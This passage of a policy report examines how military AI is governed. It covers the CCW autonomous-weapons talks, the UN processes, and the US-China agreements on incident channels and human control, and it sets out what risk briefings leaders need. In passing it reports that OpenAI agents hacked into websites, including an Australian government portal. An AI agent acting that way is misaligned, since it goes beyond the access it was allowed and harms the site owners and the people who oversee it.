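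Data and suppliers received little attention. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta complain in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that delegates treated data as a neutral technical input, barely discussed the companies that build these systems, and set aside only one hour for existing and emerging proposals for rules. The three work for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, and worry mainly that armed forces build target lists from mass surveillance without a proper legal basis. The Minab record is a different data problem, but it is another reason to give the subject more time. Companies will probably have to be part of any solution, since they write the software that would warn about an old record or block it.

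The United States did not attend the meeting. Russia attended and said it could accept a dialogue on military AI if the dialogue worked by consensus and involved all the major powers. Its delegates called the REAIM process "destructive" and, according to Klare, firmly opposed any binding measures. They proposed moving the subject to the UN Disarmament Commission, which also decides by consensus. Earlier in the year, a US objection to an agenda item on emerging technologies had limited the commission to informal discussions of its working methods. Just Security raises the possibility that the Russian proposal was mischievous. China had voted for the resolution and supported a new UN process, and it criticised the United States for weak oversight of its AI companies. Just Security still predicts that China will be cautious about rules that would limit its own armed forces.

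Most states at the meeting wanted a new UN process open to every country, and many saw an open-ended working group, which any member can join, as the obvious form. The earliest chance to set one up was the First Committee's session in October 2026. The committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. It is unclear whether the committee also made a decision on military AI in general. The sponsors, the Netherlands and South Korea, had a reason to wait, because many governments first wanted to see what the CCW would decide in November.

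CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, adopted another AI resolution that November, drafted by Russia, by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The resolution is about access to technology and expressly excludes military uses.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW has fewer members than the General Assembly, but its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They set up an expert group on autonomous weapons in 2016 and agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises a 2023 report in which the group concluded that states should limit the types of targets such weapons can engage and the duration and scope of their operations. That year the parties asked the group to draft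 the elements of an instrument, leaving open whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over the next three years and worked from a single draft, which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly revised.

By December 2025, delegates to the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had reached provisional consensus on fairly specific wording in the group's draft, *Rolling text* (2025). Under this wording, states would not use an autonomous weapon if they could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. They would restrict the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and ensure that people could deactivate the weapon in time. The weapon would not be allowed to significantly change its own mission without human intervention. States would also test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators,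 take steps against automation bias and biased data sets, and set up internal procedures to investigate incidents.

Much of that list would apply to decision-support systems with small changes. For example, the Israeli officers who spent 20 seconds on a name needed protection against automation bias at least as much as drone operators do.

A later draft, from July 2026, went further on the technology by requiring autonomous weapons to meet standards of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, as ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains. The ICRC urged states to keep this wording, to add its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and to confine all others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Other objects can quickly stop being military targets. An army might use a civilian bus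 to carry soldiers in the morning and return it to its ordinary route by the afternoon, and a weapon that still has the bus on its target list would then attack civilians.

The group's last session began on August 31. On September 3, the chair circulated a revised draft without an earlier paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring unlawful autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, he said that some delegations could not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and warned against further cuts. The American delegate praised the overall approach but wanted more work on how the text stated the law. Two diplomats told Le Poidevin, reporting for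 Reuters, that outside the meeting the United States had formally approached at least six governments to seek support for its position.

On the evening of September 4, with the mandate about to expire, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. Delegates adopted the text in the early hours of the next day. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what was cut from earlier drafts. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, where earlier drafts covered all international law. Human Rights Watch blames several states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text.

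The best-known complaint came from *The Washington Post* on September 26. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises the *Post* as reporting that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. The closest measure in the December draft was that a person would assess the legal obligations in relation to the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions, though the *Post* may have meant a later draft. The adopted text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, but the more specific duty to have a person check a target appears to have gone.

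The chair had acknowledged on September 3 that some delegations did not consider the terms in this part of the draft to be agreed terms of humanitarian law. This is a reasonable objection to "explainability", which can mean anything from a full account of a model's reasoning to a box marking a vehicle in an image. It is less convincing for "reliability", which engineers routinely measure. Delegates could also have defined the terms instead of deleting them. Some of the substance may survive in vaguer form. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair told a preparatory meeting a week later that the agreed elements require that it be possible to understand how an autonomous weapon's use and effects will vary with the circumstances.

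### Whether the Geneva text reaches decision support

The Geneva text does not cover ordinary decision-support systems. Its December draft defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Software such as Maven and Lavender does not engage targets, so it does not meet this definition, however much it influences the person who engages them.

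Delegates argued at length over the word "identify". The draft had earlier referred only to weapons that "select and engage" a target. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, calls the functions in the definition one of the most debated issues of the week. The chair then put "identify" back, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Each added verb can narrow the definition, because a weapon qualifies only if it can identify, select and engage a target by itself. If a separate program identifies the target and the weapon then selects and engages it, a government could argue that the weapon is not autonomous.

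The chair tried to close some of these loopholes on the last day. According to a United Nations transcript, he said the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. An operator who gives a weapon a category of targets and lets it find them is still using an autonomous weapon. The chair distinguished this from giving the weapon a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, that the people planning the attack have determined themselves.

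On the chair's reading, a drone sent to destroy any rocket launcher it finds in a valley is an autonomous weapon. A drone sent to hit six launchers that an officer picked from a photograph apparently is not. But a ranking program may have picked the six, and the officer may have approved them with one click. Formally, the officer has still determined the group. A government could therefore claim that the text covers neither the program, which only gives advice, nor the drone, which only follows instructions, even though together they have found, chosen and destroyed the targets with very little human thought.

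The Zaporizhzhia strike would also be hard to classify. Delegates left the definition open to change, so the next round of talks could settle such cases. Covering software like Maven would be harder, because the group's mandate concerns autonomous weapons.

### The two-year mandate

The September text left the CCW parties to decide what to do with the elements. By then, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the 128 CCW parties. Keaten (2026) reports in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* that the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC renewed a joint appeal for bans and restrictions on August 25, warning that the risks had "intensified". Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing. Panama proposed that if states insisted on one, they should at least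 cut it to five days of meetings.

The review conference in November worked by consensus, so a majority could not decide the outcome. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The mandate of November 21 gives the expert group two years. The conference's president expects it to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate.

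Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged its limits, since the Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, spoke of a "watered-down mandate" and warned that delay puts civilians at risk while the weapons are already on the battlefield.

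The campaigners are right about the delay, but the choice of "develop" over "negotiate" in the mandate probably matters less than they suggest. Under the consensus rule, a mandate to "negotiate" would not have obliged Russia or the United States to accept a treaty, and the group can still recommend one under a mandate to "develop". The wording does give opponents an argument for moving slowly, since there is no agreement yet that the result should be law.

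### The case against new binding rules

The states that oppose a treaty still accept that autonomous weapons should be subject to law. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies to these weapons in full, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepted that people must keep control over the weapons but wanted each state to decide how. The United States takes a similar position. *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, says that both countries prefer national guidelines and that the United States sought flexibility over how people exercise their judgment.

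Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Some could, for instance if an accurate weapon replaces an artillery barrage. But armed forces have not published the error rates that would show this, and a state that relies on this argument should be asked to provide them.

India is concerned that rules could hold back legitimate research and stigmatise a technology that is still changing. It also pointed out that states face different threats. In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group that criticised the opponents of negotiations, lists India, the United States, Russia and Israel as the main ones. China publicly favours a binding instrument, but in KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, Amnesty International includes it among the countries that prefer national guidelines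 or existing law.

Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated for the record before the adoption that the word "must" in the elements could only refer to obligations a state already has. It did not want others to cite the text later as proof of customary law. It also denied that the references to control and human judgment create a new standard, or that the text obliges anyone to share source code or training data. The American delegate said that because the states in the room belong to different treaties, a new instrument that repeated the Protocol's duties could bind states to rules they had decided not to accept.

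The claim that existing law is enough looks strongest where a proposed rule only restates that law. Planners already had to do everything feasible to verify that the building in Minab was a military target, and a treaty repeating this duty would probably have made no difference. But the law does not specify how old an image can be, or whether 20 seconds is long enough to verify a name. National guidelines could settle such questions, as Russia and the United States would prefer, but other states could not be sure that anyone followed them, and a government could change them in the middle of a war.

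### What the texts cover

The table compares the four bodies of text with the components a deliberate framework would need. The CCW entries come from public accounts of the adopted elements and, where noted, from the December 2025 draft.

| Text | Leader briefings | Data rules | Oversight standards | Crisis mechanisms | Includes decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | Steps against bias, and data sources that a state's own staff can audit | Training in a system's limits and in automation bias | Ability to switch off a faulty system, but no contact between states | Yes |
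| REAIM documents, 2023–2026 | Risk assessments, with no required content | Safeguards against biased data | "Appropriate" human involvement, testing and training | General support for confidence-building measures | Yes |
| Resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 | None | None | None | Miscalculation and escalation named as risks, with no procedure | Yes |
| CCW elements, September 2026 | Use and effects that people can understand | Steps against biased data sets in the December draft | Human control and judgment, with few practical measures left | Internal investigation of incidents in the December draft, but no contact between states | No |

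The initiatives' texts devote more space to oversight than to any other topic, but they don't specify how much time a reviewer needs or when a reviewer can refuse a target. The CCW's December draft came closest to an operational standard, with its limits on area, duration and number of attacks. Those limits suit a weapon that searches an area by itself, but they would not help an officer who has to approve a list of 1,000 targets.

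The texts' provisions on data focus on bias, a serious problem for a system such as Lavender, which was trained to recognise militants from examples that included civil-defence workers. The outdated record in Minab was a more ordinary error. None of the texts sets a maximum age for target records, requires someone to update no-strike lists, or requires a warning about an old record to block the strike.

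The Declaration gives senior officials the job of oversight but does not specify what their staff must tell them. The July draft's standards of predictability and reliability could have partly addressed this, because a state would have needed to know how often a weapon fails, and under what conditions, to show that it met them.

These texts are weakest on crises. If an American boarding party had seized the Chinese ship because of the chatbot's mistake, neither government would have found guidance in them on whom to call or what to disclose. In the closest proposal in Geneva, the United States suggested at the preparatory meeting that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, partly as a confidence-building measure. Such exchanges could make a later crisis easier to manage, but they are no substitute for an incident channel, which two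 governments could open without waiting for the other 126 parties to the CCW.

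## What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China have agreed to open an incident channel of this kind. They announced it in September 2026, after a summit in Washington, but have not said who will staff it or what counts as an incident. They have also affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and they have started a dialogue on AI. By the American account, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should be involved in military decisions. This agreement matters most for targeting, but it is the only one that neither government has put in writing.

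### Geneva and Lima, 2024

US and Chinese officials held their first meeting specifically on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the meeting focused on military applications, and the United States sent technical experts from the White House and the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

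The talks produced no joint statement, joint project or new rules, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* in the newsletter Geopolitechs. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American limits on chip exports. Both sides still called the meeting constructive.

That November, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, which makes it their firmest shared commitment on military AI. But it covers only one decision, which neither government was proposing to give to a machine. It does not cover software that warns of incoming missiles or recommends a response, so a president could keep full control of the decision and still act on a false alarm. It also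 does not apply to conventional targeting.

Some Chinese scholars want to build on the Lima commitment. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises proposals by Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Sun would extend the commitment to other nuclear powers, including Russia, and add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. The two governments did not pursue these proposals at the time, and held no further formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

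### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths, but does not mention AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) does not mention AI either, although Wang mentioned an agreement to hold more military exchanges.

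The agreement on AI became public four days after the visit, when a reporter asked about it at a press briefing in Beijing. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo did not say what the dialogue would cover.

American officials gave confirmation only in interviews. Asked on Fox News whether the two countries might set up guardrails, Trump said "That could be", and added that this was hard to do while they were competing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, but about a different problem. He wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, and expected talks within four to eight weeks.

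They took about four months. Chen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, that Bessent would lead the American side. The Chinese Commerce Ministry later said the dialogue took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). In 2024, by contrast, the National Security Council and the State Department had led the American side.

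There was a practical case for the change because the trade negotiators already met often and had a fairly stable working relationship, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The analysis also predicted that their involvement would pull the agenda towards export controls and the governance of AI models. Trade officials may be good at starting talks with a rival, but they do not run targeting staffs and cannot easily make promises for people who do. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that without agencies able to define thresholds and authorise follow-through, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process".

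### Washington, September 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, after which each government published its own list of results. The seventh item on China's list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House list, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), includes the same two things but says the next exchange will take place "by" November. It also calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and says the leaders agreed to use that term. The Chinese list doesn't mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

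The accounts differ more on military communication. After its eight numbered items, the Chinese government added that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The White House left this out. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that neither the Pentagon nor US Indo-Pacific Command had publicly confirmed the plan by September 27. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, first attributes the military plan to both sides but later attributes the memorandum to China's Foreign Ministry alone.

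The summit took place less than a week after CNN revealed that a chatbot's error had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. No published source shows that the ship report caused the September agreement on an incident channel. The two governments had agreed on the dialogue in May, and Reuters had reported the plans for it on September 4, two weeks before CNN's story. Officials could have known about the near miss since the spring and had it in mind, but nobody has said so.

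Trump set limits on what the United States would share. On the day the lists came out, he told reporters that the country was at least a year ahead of China in AI and said, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. An incident channel can work without access to either side's models, but only if at least one side is willing to disclose that a system made a mistake.

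### The November meetings

Neither government appears to have reported a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. The Korea Times had expected the promised exchange to be Trump and Xi's meeting at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, and that meeting may have been the only exchange.

Neither government has published an agenda that includes targeting. Bessent came closest before the meeting, when he said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The second subject could include targeting if somebody raised it. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu said the real questions about the channel were how the text would define an "incident" and "who sits at each end". The two governments have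 not publicly answered either question.

The armed forces held their own meetings. On November 2 and 3, officials from the two defence departments met in Washington as the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* calls this the group's first meeting, but according to Global Times (2026), the Chinese Defence Ministry counted it as the fourth. It was probably the first since the September summit. The Pentagon said the participants discussed more channels for managing crises and ways to exchange information quickly, but gave no details of any agreement. From November 18 to 20, officers met in Shanghai to review the rules that their ships and aircraft follow when they encounter each other.

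Published accounts of these meetings do not mention a signing of the memorandum or any discussion of AI. The memorandum was apparently still unsigned two months after China promised it "as soon as possible". Its contents are also unknown. World Journal notes that the Chinese announcement did not say whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set procedures for the existing ones or define which events would trigger a call. It could still help with an AI error even if it does not mention AI, because once a boarding party sets off in response to a mistaken AI report about a ship's cargo, the result is a dangerous encounter at sea like any other.

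Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on the military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he put it slightly differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

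Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the same day. The White House had not responded to a request for more information about the agreement when the Epoch Times published its report, *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

The Chinese account differs in substance. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. This was Xi's own proposal, with no reference to military decisions or to Trump's agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does record one agreement between the two sides, an action plan for their general relationship. The Chinese side could have recorded a deal on military AI in the same account if it had wanted to.

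Trump and Xi had another opportunity the same day, when they met Vladimir Putin and the three issued a joint declaration. Global Times' *Full text* (2026) lists four points, on UN reform, petroleum, international courts and nuclear weapons, but none on AI. They did promise a dialogue on nuclear risks, where Russia could take up the Lima commitment, as Sun had suggested.

VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, confirms that the understanding Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Bessent may still have reported it accurately, since presidents often agree on things their staffs never write down. But a Chinese officer who wanted to know what Xi had accepted could consult only an American television interview.

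### The two accounts side by side

| Point | American account | Chinese account | In a written statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | Affirmed by both presidents | The same | Yes, from both governments |
| Agreement to start an AI dialogue, May 2026 | Interviews with Trump and Bessent, with nothing in the fact sheet | Foreign Ministry spokesperson, four days after the visit | Chinese side only |
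| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Established, with the next exchange by November | Agreed, with the next exchange in November | Yes, from both governments |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Yes, from both governments |
| The term "super intelligence", September 2026 | Agreed | Absent | American side only |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication, September 2026 | Absent from the fact sheet | To be concluded "as soon as possible" | Chinese side only |
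| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi called for human control of AI in general | No |

### What the Shenzhen wording leaves open

Bessent's versions of the understanding do not match. A rule about "any military decisions" that AI makes would cover even software that picks a supply route, while a rule about how a major operation is "launched" would cover only the start of a few operations. The exact wording of a television interview should not be read too closely, but there is no written agreement to consult.

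TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which military actions are major. Defining them by size would give odd results. The attack on the school in Minab would be minor, because it was one strike among more than 1,000 that day. If the whole day's bombing counted as one operation, that operation would be major, but a single human order to begin would then satisfy the rule for every target on the list. A definition based on consequences would fit the danger better, because a small raid on the wrong ship could start a war. However, planners often cannot predict those consequences, especially when the software has misidentified the target.

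"Involved" is just as loose. It could describe a president who orders a campaign, an officer who approves a list, or an operator who watches each weapon and can stop it. It also covers the Israeli officers who said they spent 20 seconds on each name. The two governments wrote of human "control" in Lima, and Xi used the same word in Shenzhen. Control is a stronger standard, since a person can be involved in a decision without being able to change it. American policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which lets the armed forces decide what is appropriate.

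It is also unclear whether software makes a "decision" when it proposes a target. A government that wants to keep using decision-support systems will say it does not, because an officer makes the final choice, even if the software has already narrowed the options. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. Liao warned that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war.

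### Three cases

Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, a ranking program puts a warehouse fourth on a list of possible missile stores. An officer looks at the file for a minute and approves a strike. The strike complies with the understanding on almost any reading, even if the warehouse turns out to hold only civilian goods. A human was involved and ordered the launch, and dropping one bomb on a warehouse is probably not a "major" action anyway. The strike would break the understanding only if the ranking itself counted as a military decision that needed human involvement, and neither government has suggested that it does.

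A drone swarm is harder to classify. A commander sends 200 drones to destroy any rocket launchers they find along a stretch of coast, and the drones divide the targets among themselves after take-off. A person launched the operation, so it passes the last test Bessent gave. But the drones select their own targets, so if an attack by 200 of them counts as a major military action, they are arguably "autonomous" in the way Bessent said the presidents had ruled out. And if humans must take part in "any" decision that AI makes, a person would have to review each launcher before a drone hit it. The United States has reason to prefer the loosest reading. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

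In the last case, a ship was almost boarded because of an AI-written report. People were involved at every stage, from the analyst to the boarding party, and no software was going to launch anything, so the Shenzhen understanding would have permitted the boarding. Yet this is the only known case in which an AI error nearly caused a confrontation between the United States and China.

The September incident channel might cover such a case, depending on how the two governments define an incident. Before the Shenzhen meeting, much of the discussion concerned AI agents acting on their own, after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. A definition written for that problem would exclude a chatbot's wrong answer in an intelligence report. A broader definition, covering any error AI contributed to, would include it. Even then, American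 officers could have used the channel only once they knew that a chatbot was behind the report, which they learned shortly before the boarding was due to begin in the spring.

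## What should leaders be told about the risks before they rely on these systems?

In the case of the Chinese ship, American officers learned almost too late that the intelligence came from a chatbot. A framework would require that leaders be told how a system can fail before they rely on it. No state has publicly adopted the written form of this, a risk-profile briefing, although parts of it already exist in arms procurement and intelligence work.

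Leaders need different information about the risks because they make different decisions. A defence minister decides whether the armed forces may use a system in a war, a theatre commander decides what to use it for, and a colonel in the operations centre approves each night's target list. A one-page briefing is enough for the minister. The commander needs test results for the relevant terrain and enemy, and the colonel mostly needs to know which entries on the list are doubtful. All of them should be briefed before first use, and again when something the tests depended on has changed, such as the region, the version of the model or the enemy's camouflage. The briefing should be written by a tester who neither sells the system nor runs the programme that bought it, since sellers and programme managers have reasons to overstate its performance.

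### Existing practice

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy does not require anything like this for decision support. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. One of CNN's sources on the ship case conceded that there is little clear guidance on how to stop AI-assisted targeting from killing civilians or friendly troops, according to *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* in The Indian Express.

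General principles are easier to find. The Pentagon adopted five in 2020, and one of them, reliability, calls for defined uses and testing across those uses. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, find similar principles in British and Indian documents, but only more generic commitments from China. Developers could follow all of these principles without anyone explaining the test results to a minister. Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 also sets out principles but no operational standard, according to a contributor to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum. The article describes a commander with ninety seconds to act on recommendations from a system they did not build or review and cannot fully audit.

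The closest proposal comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to require a standard "model card" for military AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. The card would list the tests assessors ran, representative training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. This covers much of what a briefing needs, but it describes the system at the time of purchase, perhaps years before anyone knows where it will be used. Commanders need the same information about the conflict they are fighting.

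One practice worth copying comes from American intelligence analysts, who are supposed to state how likely a judgment is to be true and, separately, how much confidence they have in it. An analyst might write that a ship is "likely" to be carrying weapons parts, which officially means a probability of 55% to 80%, and then add that confidence is low because the judgment depends entirely on one intercepted call. Targeting software usually gives a score without a separate statement of confidence. A score of 80% may not mean that the system is right 80% of the time unless someone has calibrated it by checking its scores against real results and adjusting them.

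A single estimate can also hide disagreement among advisers. In 2011, Barack Obama's advisers looked at much the same evidence about a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and gave him different estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was there. In her essay *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), as summarised in HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo imagines an AI system merging those estimates into one figure, 63.7%. The figure would have looked more precise, but Obama would not have known who disagreed or why. Yarhi-Milo also expects the CIA, the State Department and the armed services to use the same models, so several agencies could appear to agree when they had all repeated one model's mistake. Leaders should therefore be told which of the agreeing sources used the same model.

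### Why "90% accurate" misleads

Suppose a surveillance system examines 100,000 objects in a region, such as vehicles, sheds and containers, and 1,000 of them are military. It detects 90% of the military objects and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones, rates that would look good to a buyer.

The system correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 military objects. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 civilian objects, which is 4,950. About 15% of the 5,850 entries on the resulting list are military, and the rest are civilian objects such as buses, greenhouses and bakeries.

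The "90% accuracy" figure is the share of military objects that the system finds. A minister who has heard only that figure will probably assume that nine entries in ten are right, so the minister needs to be told what share of the objects it flags are military. Overall accuracy, the share of all objects that the system classifies correctly, is an even worse guide. Here it is about 95%, yet a program that never flagged anything would score 99%.

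The calculation is simpler in odds. Before the system looks, the odds that any given object is military are 1 to 99. The system is 18 times as likely to flag a military object as a civilian one (90% against 5%), so a flag raises the odds to 18 to 99, which is a probability of about 15%. With the same system and a different share of real targets, the answer changes enormously:

| Military objects among 100,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
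|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 4,995 | about 2% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | about 15% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | about 67% |
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 2,500 | about 95% |

Testers can easily produce the bottom row by accident. If half the pictures in their test set show tanks, 95% of the flags will be right in the test but only 15% will be right in the region, even though nothing is wrong with the software. The share of correct flags can also fall during a war without any change to the software. If 10,000 of the objects are military at first and the enemy then withdraws 9,000 of them, the share drops from two in three to one in six.

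Better detection would barely help. Even if the system found all 1,000 military objects, only 17% of its flags would be correct. To raise that to 90%, its makers would have to cut the share of non-military objects it wrongly flags from 5% to about 0.1%.

Whether a 15% hit rate is acceptable depends on how staff use the flags. If they use them to decide where to point a drone's camera, the system is very useful, because it raises the hit rate from one in a hundred to one in six or seven. If they use them as a list of things to bomb, the result would be disastrous unless reviewers removed nearly all the false entries. The briefing therefore has to give the figure together with the intended use.

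The Israeli army's reported figure for Lavender was also 90%. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites a reading of such a figure as the share of identified targets that were legitimate. On that reading, it is the number a leader needs, and it is far better than the 15% in the example. Two ministers could therefore both be told "90%" when the share of legitimate targets on one system's list was six times the share on the other's. The Lavender figure still omits how many militants the system missed and how strictly the army defined a militant.

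### What the briefing should contain

Error rates mean little unless leaders also know the setting in which testers measured them. According to ARI, Maven's image recognition was trained on data from American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan. When users applied it to refugee movements in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it was not much use, and the training data needed satellite images of Ukraine. The software had no bug, but its training data did not cover that landscape, and it had no way to alert users to the problem.

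Briefings should next describe known failure modes in words that a non-engineer can use. ICRC's *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) describes problems with unfamiliar data, hallucinated patterns, and systems that pursue the goal of eliminating combatants regardless of the harm to civilians. Some failures have more to do with how a system is controlled than with how it recognizes targets. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after a Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado, the US Army kept its launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Then a tactical director ordered launchers to ready status, only as a preparation, and the system automatically attacked a friendly aircraft. The director either did not know that the order would have this effect or forgot it under pressure. Any briefing on the Patriot should have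 stated at the top that putting launchers in ready status could cause the system to fire automatically.

Tests should also include people trying to fool the system. A few pieces of tape on a stop sign have made image-recognition software read it as a speed limit sign, and an enemy with an intelligence service can use more sophisticated methods. If nobody tried to fool the system during trials, the briefing should label the error rate as a peacetime figure that may not hold in war.

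Staffs can calculate in advance how long checking will take. At ten minutes each, the 5,850 flags in the example would take one analyst 975 hours, or ten analysts working around the clock about four days. If the commander wants the strikes tomorrow, someone should be required to report that deadline alongside the time needed for checking.

A briefing for the recognition program in the warehouse case might look like this (every entry is invented):

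| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Error rates by setting | In open farmland, 6 flags in 10 were right. In towns, 2 in 10. Nobody has tested it in snow. |
| Known failure modes | It mistakes refrigerated food lorries for missile carriers, more often at night. |
| Age of the data | The newest training images are 14 months old. A third of the site records have had no review for five years. |
| Behaviour under deception | Inflatable decoys fooled it in 7 trials out of 10. |
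| Time left for checking | 40 seconds per target at the planned pace. In trials, reviewers needed six minutes to find a planted error. |
| Third states | It cannot tell whose personnel are inside a building. Two consulates and a port with foreign ships lie within the search area. |

The most useful entry may be the one about snow. Testers naturally report what they have measured, so if they don't mention winter, a reader can easily assume the system works in winter. The last row is short but deserves close attention, because a mistake that would be a tragedy if the lorry belonged to a local dairy could start a war if it belonged to a nuclear power.

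### How language models behave in simulated crises

Leaders and their staffs can also ask a language model what to do about a rival, but an image classifier's error rates don't show how reliable that advice is. Researchers can't test models on real nuclear crises, so they use simulated ones.

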